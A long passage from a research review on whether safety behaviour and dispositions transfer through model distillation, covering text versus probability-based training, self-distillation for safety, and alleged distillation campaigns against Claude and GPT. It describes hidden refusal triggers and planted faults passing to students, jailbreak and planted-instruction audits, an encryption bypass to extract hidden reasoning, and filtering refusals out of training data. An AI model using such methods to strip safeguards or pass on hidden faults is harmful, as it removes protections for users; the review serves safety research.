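A teacher's character affects the student even when the teacher writes only about science, so a developer should check how candidate teachers behave as well as how accurate they are. Answers from the unaltered Qwen3-32B made the Qwen2.5 student more protective of people, while answers from the unaltered Mistral model made it less protective, even though the Mistral model was slightly more protective than the student had been before training.

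Good dispositions can cross between families in this way, but a developer can't rely on it. The harm-avoiding Qwen teacher improved all three students, but the harm-avoiding Mistral teacher affected Granite no more than the unaltered Mistral teacher did. Dang and colleagues' cautious agent also failed to make its student safer on ambiguous tasks, even though the two had the same weights.

Narrow rules are probably harder to pass on than general tendencies. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on their text inherited little of this behaviour, but other students inherited the teachers' broader benchmark-related behaviour, even from number sequences. Refusing one kind of dangerous request is similarly conditional, so a developer who wants that refusal should demonstrate it.

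The replacement experiments suggest that a developer could have a well-behaved teacher answer only the prompts most closely related to a known problem and leave the rest to a more capable model. This worked for blackmail with about 5% of the prompts, and honest answers to a small set of questions about China had a similar effect on censorship. The right prompts are hard to find, since role-play is not obviously related to blackmail.

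Even a disposition that transfers may not appear in every setting. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on numbers generated by the previous one. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers to questions about animals, and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the default system prompt, the tenth never mentioned owls, although its internal activations still showed the preference. A student that acquired a careful disposition in the same way could pass the developer's tests and then stop behaving carefully when a customer used a different system prompt.

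## Teacher probabilities in place of teacher text

A single written response doesn't show the teacher's confidence, or how the teacher would have continued a harmful answer the student had already begun. The teacher's probabilities contain both, so comparing students trained on text with students trained on probabilities helps show what written demonstrations leave out.

### On-policy distillation step by step

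In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt in its own words. The teacher then processes the prompt and the student's answer but writes nothing. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The updated student then answers the next prompts, so the training text changes as the student does. The loss is

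$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(j\mid h_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid h_t)}{\pi^*(j\mid h_t)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ and the student's responses $y$, $h_t$ stands for the prompt and the part of the response before position $t$, $j$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $\pi^*$ is the teacher. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence, with the student's distribution first.

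Suppose the student opens its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sure" with probability 0.7 and with "I", as in "I can't help", with probability 0.3. The teacher's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at this token is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.1}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.9}=1.36-0.33=1.03\text{ nats}$$

Training reduces the loss by moving probability from "Sure" to "I". The loss reaches zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but the student then still opens with "Sure" one time in ten, as the teacher does. A safety filter on written responses would have removed those openings, so a developer who switches from text to probabilities loses that protection.

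Versions of the method differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists three versions, which use the whole vocabulary, a subset of likely tokens, or only the token the student wrote. In the last version, the feedback is the log of the teacher's probability for that token minus the log of the student's. In the example, "Sure" gets −1.95 and "I" gets 1.10, so training makes "Sure" less likely when the student writes it.

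A developer can also have the teacher write the text and train the student on the teacher's full probability distribution at each position, usually with the forward KL. This is still off-policy, but it gives the student much more information than SFT does.

### Text and probabilities on the same prompts

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* compares SFT with this off-policy use of probabilities. Its teachers refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The researchers trained students on 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly, using either the teacher's written answers or its probabilities. Each student came from the same family as its teacher, either Qwen3 or Gemma. The table shows the percentage of prompts containing the trigger that the students refused.

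| Teacher | Student | Before training | Teacher's text | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

The trigger in these results was a set of common words, including "name" and "many". With three less common triggers, the Qwen3-1.7B student trained on probabilities refused only 10.5% to 17.0% of the time. This is probably because the common words also occur separately in ordinary questions, where they may slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing. If that probability is 2%, a single written answer will almost never be a refusal, but the teacher's probabilities include the 2% every time. Most of the results come from single runs, but the difference between training on text and training on probabilities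 is far too large to be sampling error.

Teacher probabilities could therefore help pass on narrow safety rules that the demonstrations don't cover, but they would pass on a planted fault just as well.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the effect of the probabilities from the effect of who writes the text. They trained teachers to behave badly in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and then trained students on unrelated harmless prompts. Each student started as a copy of its teacher from before the harmful training. All methods used the same prompts and number of updates, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table shows how often (%) the models gave coherent but misaligned answers.

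| Model | Teacher | SFT on teacher's text | Probabilities on teacher's text | Probabilities on student's text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

Nearly all of the increase came from adding the probabilities. Having the student write the text added at most 1.3 points. Removing the student's own misaligned answers before each update made no difference, so the teacher's scores on harmless answers must also have changed the student.

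In another test, Askin and colleagues had one badly behaved model write the responses and another supply the probabilities. A Qwen3-14B student gave misaligned answers 51.7% of the time when the model supplying the probabilities had learned to give bad medical tutoring and the one writing the responses had learned to write bad sports summaries. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 12.8%. The model that supplied the probabilities therefore mattered much more than the one that wrote the text.

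Restoring good behaviour took less information from the teacher. When the researchers gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, all three methods, including SFT on text alone, brought them back close to their original level. They suggest this was easier because the students had already had extensive safety training. Written demonstrations may therefore be enough to restore a behaviour the student once had, but this result doesn't show that they can teach it a new one.

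### Behaviour the student rarely shows

The reverse KL has a weakness when the student almost never behaves as the teacher does. Suppose the student refuses with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$, and write $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, derive how fast $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ changes for a choice between two options, with step size $\eta$:

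$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\big(\operatorname{logit}(q)-\operatorname{logit}(p)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p)$$

With $p=0.3$ and $q=0.9$, as in the earlier example, the rates are similar, at $1.28\eta$ for the reverse KL and $1.20\eta$ for the forward KL. If the student refuses once in a thousand times, the rates are $0.018\eta$ and $1.80\eta$, so the reverse KL moves the student about a hundred times more slowly.

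The test used teachers that ended a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake their students almost never made. In 42 training steps on the students' own text, the forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while the reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. When training with the reverse KL lasted five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the error, so the reverse KL had delayed the error but not permanently prevented it. A Qwen3 student that already made the error in 0.11% of its outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within the 42 steps. The formula correctly predicted which version would pass on the error, but not how quickly. Every teacher and student came from the same developer's line of models.

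The delay helps developers keep out a teacher's occasional faults, but it could slow the transfer of refusals to a base model that hardly ever refuses. Such a student might need to train on some written refusals before on-policy distillation has many refusals to reinforce.

### Aligning two tokenizers

The loss compares the two models' probabilities token by token, so both models must split text in the same way. Models from different families rarely do. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refusal that mentions ammonium nitrate. The teacher's tokenizer treats "ammonium" as one token, while the Llama student's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". After that word, the teacher's fifth token might be the student's sixth.

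They used an existing method, GOLD (General On-policy Logit Distillation), which groups tokens so that each group covers the same text in both models. It then multiplies the probabilities within each group. If the student gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" 0.9, its probability for the whole word is 0.45, which can be compared with the teacher's probability for "ammonium".

The models also have different vocabularies, so they assign probabilities to different sets of tokens at each position. GOLD pairs the tokens that are spelled identically in both vocabularies and compares their probabilities. For the remaining tokens, it sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares those at the same rank. An older method, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), compares all probabilities by rank. It also pairs tokens by their position in the sequence, so after "ammonium"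 it compares the models' predictions for different words.

Other researchers handle the unmatched tokens differently. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a strict version that uses only aligned positions and shared vocabulary. *SimCT* (2026) reports that matching only shared tokens discards useful information, and recovers some of it by comparing short continuations that both tokenizers can produce. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) reports that distillation between model families works well with aligned chunks of text, but it tests only models below 8B parameters.

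### A teacher pretrained for safety

Shang and colleagues wanted to transfer safety that survives later fine-tuning. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages as safe text and turning the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. SafeLM stays safe after fine-tuning, but it is weak at general tasks.

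The students were ordinary pretrained models. Each responded to prompts from SafeLM's safety data while SafeLM supplied the probabilities. Each also trained on ordinary instruction and safety data to learn to follow instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of harmful requests before and after this fine-tuning, and the average accuracy (%) on four general tests.

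| Student | Safety training | ASR before | ASR after | General accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Ordinary | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | SafeLM's text and probabilities | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | On-policy, SafeLM's probabilities | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy, SafeLM's probabilities | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.1 |
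| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | On-policy, SafeLM's probabilities | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.5 |

With on-policy distillation, the SmolLM2 student's ASR rose by 5.00 points after fine-tuning, compared with 11.58 with ordinary safety training. SmolLM2 is the standard version of the teacher, with the same architecture and tokenizer, so the Llama students are the real test of transfer between distant families. Their ASR rose by 9.87 points instead of 18.19 for the 3B model, and by 11.42 instead of 16.19 for the 8B model. On-policy distillation therefore reduced the rise by 57% in SmolLM2, 46% in the 3B Llama and 29% in the 8B Llama. SafeLM's own ASR rose by only 0.64 points, so much of its robustness did not transfer.

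The benefit for the 3B student may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the balance between the two parts of the training partly by this student's results on the same measure. The benefit for the 8B student was uneven. After fine-tuning, its ASR on JailbreakBench was 18%, compared with 15% after ordinary safety training. The method also depended on good tokenizer alignment. With ULD instead of GOLD, the 3B student's ASR after fine-tuning was 23.58%, worse than with ordinary safety training.

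The off-policy student trained on text that SafeLM had written. Before fine-tuning, it was almost as safe as the on-policy student, and after fine-tuning, it was slightly less safe than the student with ordinary safety training. But the off-policy student also learned from SafeLM's probabilities, using the forward KL, so these results don't show what SafeLM's text would achieve alone, or separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of the KL direction. The researchers ran this comparison only on SmolLM2.

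The success of on-policy training also depended on the teacher. When the teacher had received only ordinary safety training, the SmolLM2 student's ASR rose from 1.78% to 15.82%. The transferred safety also had limits under fine-tuning. The researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers and used a different test. With 10% harmful data, the on-policy student's ASR was 51.0%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary safety training. With 20% or more, the two were about equally unsafe.

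SafeLM also helped a Qwen model that answers questions about images. After fine-tuning on science questions, the model's ASR on harmful image prompts rose from 0% to 33.3% with ordinary safety training, but only to 8.8% with SafeLM as teacher. The student taught by SafeLM had trained for longer, including on the same safety data, so the teacher may not explain the whole difference.

### Dispositions from probabilities alone

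Tang and Yen's student models had picked up a willingness to risk harm from a teacher's written science answers. Tang and Yen then repeated the experiment without any text by the teacher. The students, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B, answered 6,943 questions themselves, and one of three Qwen3-32B teachers scored only the tokens in those answers. Qwen2.5 shares the teacher's tokenizer, but Granite does not, so for Granite the researchers compared probabilities over the smallest chunks of text that began and ended at a token boundary in both models. The table shows how often (%) the students protected people on ManagerBench, averaged over three runs.

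| Student | Before training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 39.5 | 33.4 | 42.5 |

Students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers differed by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite, and the difference was statistically significant in all six pairs of runs. The disposition can therefore transfer between families without training the student on any of the teacher's text. For Qwen2.5, though, almost all of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher making its students worse, since students of the harm-avoiding teacher did no better than those of the unaltered one.

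With written answers, the average gaps had been about 23 and 20 points. Text seems to have worked better here, the reverse of what Askin and colleagues found. But the on-policy runs used a tenth of the peak learning rate and a quarter as many updates, and Tang and Yen did not tune their settings. The two experiments on text and probabilities also used different students, so the comparison can't show whether text or probabilities transfer a disposition better between families.

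In every on-policy run, Granite's accuracy on unseen questions fell below its original level. In an early attempt with a different way of assigning credit to tokens, the average response shrank from 449 tokens to 6 within 125 steps, because shorter responses left fewer tokens on which the models' predictions could differ.

### A student that teaches itself

On-policy distillation doesn't need an outside teacher. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, with a safety instruction added to its prompt. They compared this method, OPSA, with ThinkSafe and SafeChain. The table gives averages over five Qwen3 and DeepSeek students. The safety score combines harmful answers and over-refusals, and higher is better.

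| Training | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Larger model's text (SafeChain) | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Student's own text (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Probabilities on the student's text (OPSA) | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA kept nearly all of the students' reasoning ability. Some of its lead in safety may come from its instruction. The researchers chose that instruction from 30 candidates by how often it turned the model's unsafe answers into safe ones, whereas they reproduced ThinkSafe in its original form.

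The probabilities also showed where in a response the model decides to refuse. The instructed copy and the original student disagreed most in the first ten tokens, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here". SFT gives those tokens no more weight than the hundreds that follow. Accordingly, OPSA did best against attacks that force the model to begin with a compliant phrase. These attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on DeepSeek's 1.5B student after OPSA, compared with 14.3% after ThinkSafe. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe for three of the five students.

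*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made the student's copy refuse by adding a fixed vector to its activations. It then applied the reverse KL to only 50 tokens associated with refusing, using 100 harmful prompts. Average ASR fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B, with little change in general ability. *PolicyAlign* (2026) instead gives the copy a written policy. It uses the reverse KL because the student must avoid breaking the policy but doesn't need to reproduce every acceptable answer.

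Like ThinkSafe, all three methods depend on safe behaviour that the student can already produce when prompted or steered.

### Teachers that provide only text

A developer who uses another model as an on-policy teacher needs that model's probabilities for text the student has written. Companies seldom release these probabilities for closed models, so a developer who wants to copy the behaviour of Claude or GPT usually has only their written responses. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* calls training on text the more realistic method. The teachers in the experiments between model families were all open models that the researchers could run themselves.

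Collecting several responses to each prompt, as Cui and Pei recommend, would recover only some of the missing information. Ten responses would probably show that a teacher refuses about half the time, but they would usually miss a habit that appears once in a hundred responses. The teacher would also have written each response from the first word, so the responses wouldn't show what it would do after the student had written "Sure".

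## Released models trained on other companies' outputs

Companies have collected responses from Claude, GPT and other closed models on a much larger scale than any safety experiment has. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of gathering over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It argued that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to make bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks.

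This claim is hard to test by observing released models. Outsiders can measure how often a finished model gives harmful answers, but they usually can't tell why, because they rarely know what the collected data contained, how the student behaved before training on it, or what safety training its developer added later.

### What the companies' evidence covers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The evidence consists of IP addresses, request metadata, payment patterns and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It concerns who collected Claude's responses and what they asked for, and Anthropic reported no safety test of the resulting models.

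The requests give the claim some indirect support. According to Anthropic, all three companies mainly wanted reasoning, coding and tool use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing its prompts. A developer who asks Claude for millions of programming solutions will see few refusals of dangerous requests, and will probably discard those as failed answers. This would explain how a student model could learn Claude's skills without its refusals, even if refusals are easy to copy.

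Anthropic also said DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was deliberately collecting examples of how to avoid a topic. It could have collected refusals of dangerous requests in the same way.

The word "safeguards" also covers protections that a student model can't learn from text. Companies run separate classifiers alongside their models to block dangerous exchanges, and they close the accounts of people who misuse the models. A student trained on Claude's responses might copy every refusal and still lack these protections. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without any classifiers its developer recommends.

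Anthropic's later wording was more careful. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) complains that developers have released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". This claim is about what developers do before release, and it could be true even if Claude's refusals transfer well. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is similarly cautious, warning that distillation can copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

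OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an attempt to obtain the private reasoning that its models write before answering. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity but gave no technical evidence for this. The incident shows that someone tried to extract reasoning, but not how a student model trained on that reasoning would respond to harmful requests.

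Anthropic and OpenAI have also trained student models on their own models' reasoning to see how much an outsider could gain. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. OpenAI ran a similar comparison in November. Students trained on full reasoning scored higher on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries and final answers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), another Chinese report.

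These results matter for security because a more skilled student is more dangerous even if it refuses as often as before. But they only measure skill, so they don't test the claim that students lose safeguards. The companies could test that claim directly by giving the same students harmful requests before and after training, and they already have the models they need.

Both companies also have a commercial interest in stopping this copying, because cheap models trained on their outputs compete with their own products. Both have used the issue to argue for tighter US export controls. Anthropic said its defences had cost it meaningful revenue because it turned away paying customers who were requesting trillions of tokens. That suggests it takes the copying seriously, but stopping a competitor could be worth the lost revenue even if the competitor's model were safe.

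### Replies and the missing comparison group

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and said that DeepSeek used the method to train R1 and V3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

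DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its pretraining data came from the web and could include text those models had generated. If DeepSeek's account is right, R1 is a poor example of a model that lost its teacher's safeguards, because it had no teacher in the usual sense.

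Independent researchers have mostly disputed how unusual the practice is. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate that the American companies were alleging breaches of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. LawAI, a legal research institute, questioned the common assumption that distillation is theft. A researcher who helped build the Olmo models called distillation an industry standard in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He wrote that NVIDIA trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models.

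This reply has little bearing on safety, but if nearly every developer trains on other companies' outputs, the effect of distillation is hard to measure. There would be hardly any released models without such training to compare with the models that had it. Comparing Chinese models with American ones would mostly show differences in how much safety work each developer did.

The same practice complicates the controlled experiments. ThePrint reported that Anthropic linked its largest case to Alibaba, which it accused of using Claude to improve the Qwen models. Qwen models are the most common students in this field. If the accusation is true of the versions researchers used, some of those students had trained on Claude's text before any experiment began. Qwen and Claude would still belong to different families by ancestry, but Claude's refusals might differ less from Qwen's earlier training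 data than researchers assumed.

### DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are much better documented. DeepSeek released all six in January 2025, and its R1 paper describes their training. The data contained about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were reasoning problems and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

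Lee and colleagues tested three of these models on HarmBench's harmful requests before trying to make the models safer. The table shows how often (%) these three and other models from the same two product lines gave a harmful response.

| Model | Developer's last stage of training | Harmful responses | Tested by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1's text | 67 | Lee and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1's text | 57 | Lee and colleagues |
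| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1's text | 52 | Lee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen's own | 68 | Lee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen's own | 53 | Lee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen's own | 38 | Lee and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen's own | 18 | Budathoki and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Meta's own | 12 | Budathoki and colleagues |

The distilled models look far worse than the ordinary instruction-tuned models in the last two rows, although two of the distilled models are larger. Tang and Yen also reported a low figure, 12.5%, for Qwen2.5-7B before they trained it on science answers. But the researchers used different judges and settings, and Lee and colleagues' version of the test seems harsher. In their test, even Qwen3-4B, which Qwen's developers had prepared for public use, gave harmful responses to 38% of the requests.

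Lee and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison. The distilled 1.5B model was 14 points worse than the slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B, and the distilled 7B model was 19 points worse than Qwen3-4B, even though larger models in this series tended to be safer. DeepSeek's models were therefore unusually unsafe for their size, but less so than the comparison with the instruction-tuned models suggests. Qwen3 is also a newer generation with different pretraining, so R1's text may not account for the whole difference.

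DeepSeek started the 1.5B and 7B models from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, the 8B model from the base version of Llama 3.1, and the 14B and 32B models from base versions of Qwen2.5. None of these was an instruction-tuned chat model that Qwen or Meta had taught to refuse. The five students therefore had few refusals for R1's text to destroy, and whatever refusals they have now came mostly from DeepSeek's data.

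DeepSeek did not design that data to teach safety. It collected the examples partway through R1's training, before the final stage of reinforcement learning, which was meant to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. The students were therefore trained on text from an earlier version of R1 that had less safety training than the public one. The non-reasoning part of the data may have included some refusals, but DeepSeek hasn't released the dataset, so outsiders can't count them.

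The 70B model is the exception, because DeepSeek started it from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two and found the distilled model less safe. Among the six models, this is the clearest sign that training on R1's text removed refusals. It doesn't show that using a teacher from another model family caused the loss, since training Llama on its own reasoning about the same problems might also have weakened its refusals.

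All three distilled models that Lee and colleagues tested became safer after being trained on refusals, so their weak safety at release was due more to DeepSeek's choice of training data than to limits on what distilled models can learn.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek's larger models

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published the most prominent independent audit, which covered several DeepSeek models, including R1-0528, an updated version of R1. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers planted to divert them from their task.

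A difference that large can't be an accident of sampling, and it matters to anyone choosing a model. It is much weaker evidence about transfer, because CAISI compared finished products and the American companies had put a lot of work into making theirs resist jailbreaks. Even if DeepSeek had trained R1 entirely on its own text, it could have got the same result by doing less of that work.

An earlier test shows why the comparison needs models that nobody suspects of distillation. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used automated jailbreaks on 50 of HarmBench's requests. R1 complied with all 50, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% and GPT-4o with 86%. If R1 did learn from OpenAI's models of that period, as the American agencies allege, GPT-4o had little resistance to this attack to pass on. Only some of the teachers then available resisted it much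 better, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which complied with 26%.

An audit could support the companies' claim more strongly if it tested the alleged teacher and student on the same requests, and also tested the student's base model after training it on an equal amount of data from other sources. Only the student's developer could easily run the second test. An outsider can at least test plain requests separately from jailbreaks. A student that refuses plain requests but complies with every jailbreak has probably learned some refusals, but not how to recognise when a disguised request should be refused.

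### The "uncensored" models of 2023

Early public chat models suggest that a model readily learns to refuse from another company's model when the training data contains refusals. In early 2023, hobbyists and academics trained Meta's raw LLaMA models on conversations with ChatGPT and on its answers to instructions. They mostly wanted to copy ChatGPT's abilities, but the trained models also began to refuse requests and lecture users as ChatGPT did.

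Eric Hartford, a software developer who objected to these refusals, argued in a 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*, that they must have come from the ChatGPT-written data because the raw models did not behave this way. He took the data for WizardLM, a popular LLaMA-based model, and used a list of typical phrases to remove responses in which ChatGPT refused or moralised. He then trained LLaMA in the usual way on the remaining examples, about 55,000 of the original 70,000, and released the result as WizardLM-Uncensored. Others soon did the same with other datasets.

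Hartford had in effect run an informal ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributes. Deleting a fifth of the data removed more than refusals, since the filtered phrases also appeared in ordinary answers with a disclaimer. But the result agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' work of the same year, in which LLaMA student models also learned ChatGPT's way of declining requests.

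This history counts against a general claim that distilled models can't keep their teacher's safeguards, because developers in 2023 had to work to remove them. But the companies' 2026 accusations describe a different kind of data. People who share their ChatGPT conversations have asked about many subjects, including ones ChatGPT declines to discuss, while a targeted campaign for coding data would rarely touch those subjects. The early students were also easy cases because they started with no refusals of their own, and their imitation of ChatGPT's refusals is weak evidence of whether they would have resisted a determined attacker.

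### Harmless data and the format of a chat

Training on harmless data can also weaken a student model's existing refusals, as happened when Budathoki and colleagues used instructions from the Dolly dataset. Each teacher was a larger model of the same brand as its student, and the students learned equally from the reference answers and their teachers' probabilities.

The Llama student's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 39.8%, although its teacher was safety-trained and nothing in the data concerned harm. Much of the increase depended on the teacher, since training on the reference answers alone raised the rate only to 22.5%. The Qwen student's rate, however, rose to about 31% with or without a teacher.

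The chat markers had a surprising effect. The researchers used them for the student, the teacher, both or neither, but always tested the student with them. The table shows attack success rates (%).

| Student's training format | Teacher's format | Llama on HarmBench | Gemma on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before distillation | | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Without markers | Without markers | 29.8 | 19.2 |
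| Without markers | With markers | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| With markers | Without markers | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| With markers | With markers | 39.8 | 51.4 |

In Budathoki and colleagues' results, the damage seems to depend mainly on whether the student's format matches the teacher's, although they conclude that the student's format is the main cause. Changing the student's format made little difference when it still didn't match the teacher's, and the large increases in damage came when the two matched. For Llama, even a match without markers did more damage than either mismatch.

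Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench reached 53.2% when it trained with markers and no teacher. With a mismatched teacher, which saw no markers, the rate was only 18.3%, even though the student was still learning from the same reference answers. The teacher may have kept the student close to its old behaviour or stopped it from learning much of anything. The comparison covers only safety, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

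Mixing the two formats was a poor compromise. When half of the examples had markers for both models, Gemma gained almost all of the improvement in following instructions, but its SORRY-Bench rate was already 38.9%.

The researchers also measured what they call the refusal direction in each student, which is the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They compared this direction before and after distillation, with a similarity of 1 meaning no change. After distillation with markers, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. Without markers, it stayed at 0.97 or higher for all three. Training with markers also halved the distance along this direction between Gemma's activations on the two kinds of prompt. Gemma had therefore partly lost its internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, which fits the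 idea that new training weakens old refusals.

However, the measure does not capture all of the damage. Without markers, the Llama student's direction was almost unchanged and separated the two kinds of prompt as well as before, but its attack success rate on HarmBench rose by nearly 18 points.

The format in which a released model is used also matters, because anyone who downloads the model can send it text without chat markers. The original Llama model, before any distillation, complied with 35.4% of HarmBench's requests without markers and 12.2% with them. The Qwen student trained without markers seemed undamaged on SORRY-Bench in the ordinary chat format, where it complied with 34.9% of requests. Without markers, it complied with 57.7%, compared with 44.9% for the original Qwen model. An auditor who tests only the official format could declare such a student safe even though its refusals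 had weakened in the other format.

### Telling the causes apart

A released student model may refuse too little because its developer never collected examples of refusals, because new training removed or weakened refusals it once had, or because the developer tried to teach refusals and the student failed to learn them. The finished models can look identical in all three cases, so an auditor needs the training data and the model from just before it was trained on that data to tell the causes apart.

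If a raw model is trained on data that contains no refusals, there is no refusal behaviour to transfer or lose. WizardLM-Uncensored fits this case, and DeepSeek's five smaller distilled models appear to come close, judging by the company's account. If the earlier model refused and the data was harmless, the training must have weakened the refusals, as in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment. The distilled 70B Llama model probably fits this second case. Both it and the model it was trained from are public, so researchers could compare their refusal directions without DeepSeek's data.

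Of the three, only failure to learn is evidence against transfer itself, and it is the hardest to find in public models. Showing it requires training data that clearly contains good refusals and a student that still complies with similar requests. The multilingual experiment with o1-mini's responses nearly met these conditions, but its students already had refusal behaviour that the training could have removed. No accused company has published the data needed to place its models in this group.

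Developers of large models also do their own safety training after collecting another model's text. Depending on how careful it is, this later training could hide a complete failure to copy the teacher's safety behaviour or undo a successful transfer. The behaviour of Kimi or R1 may therefore reflect this training more than anything its developer took from Claude or GPT.

Nemotron may be the best model family for testing whether demonstration data transfers safety behaviour, because NVIDIA has published its post-training data as well as its models. An auditor could count the refusals in that data, identify which model wrote them, and train the same base model with and without the refusals.
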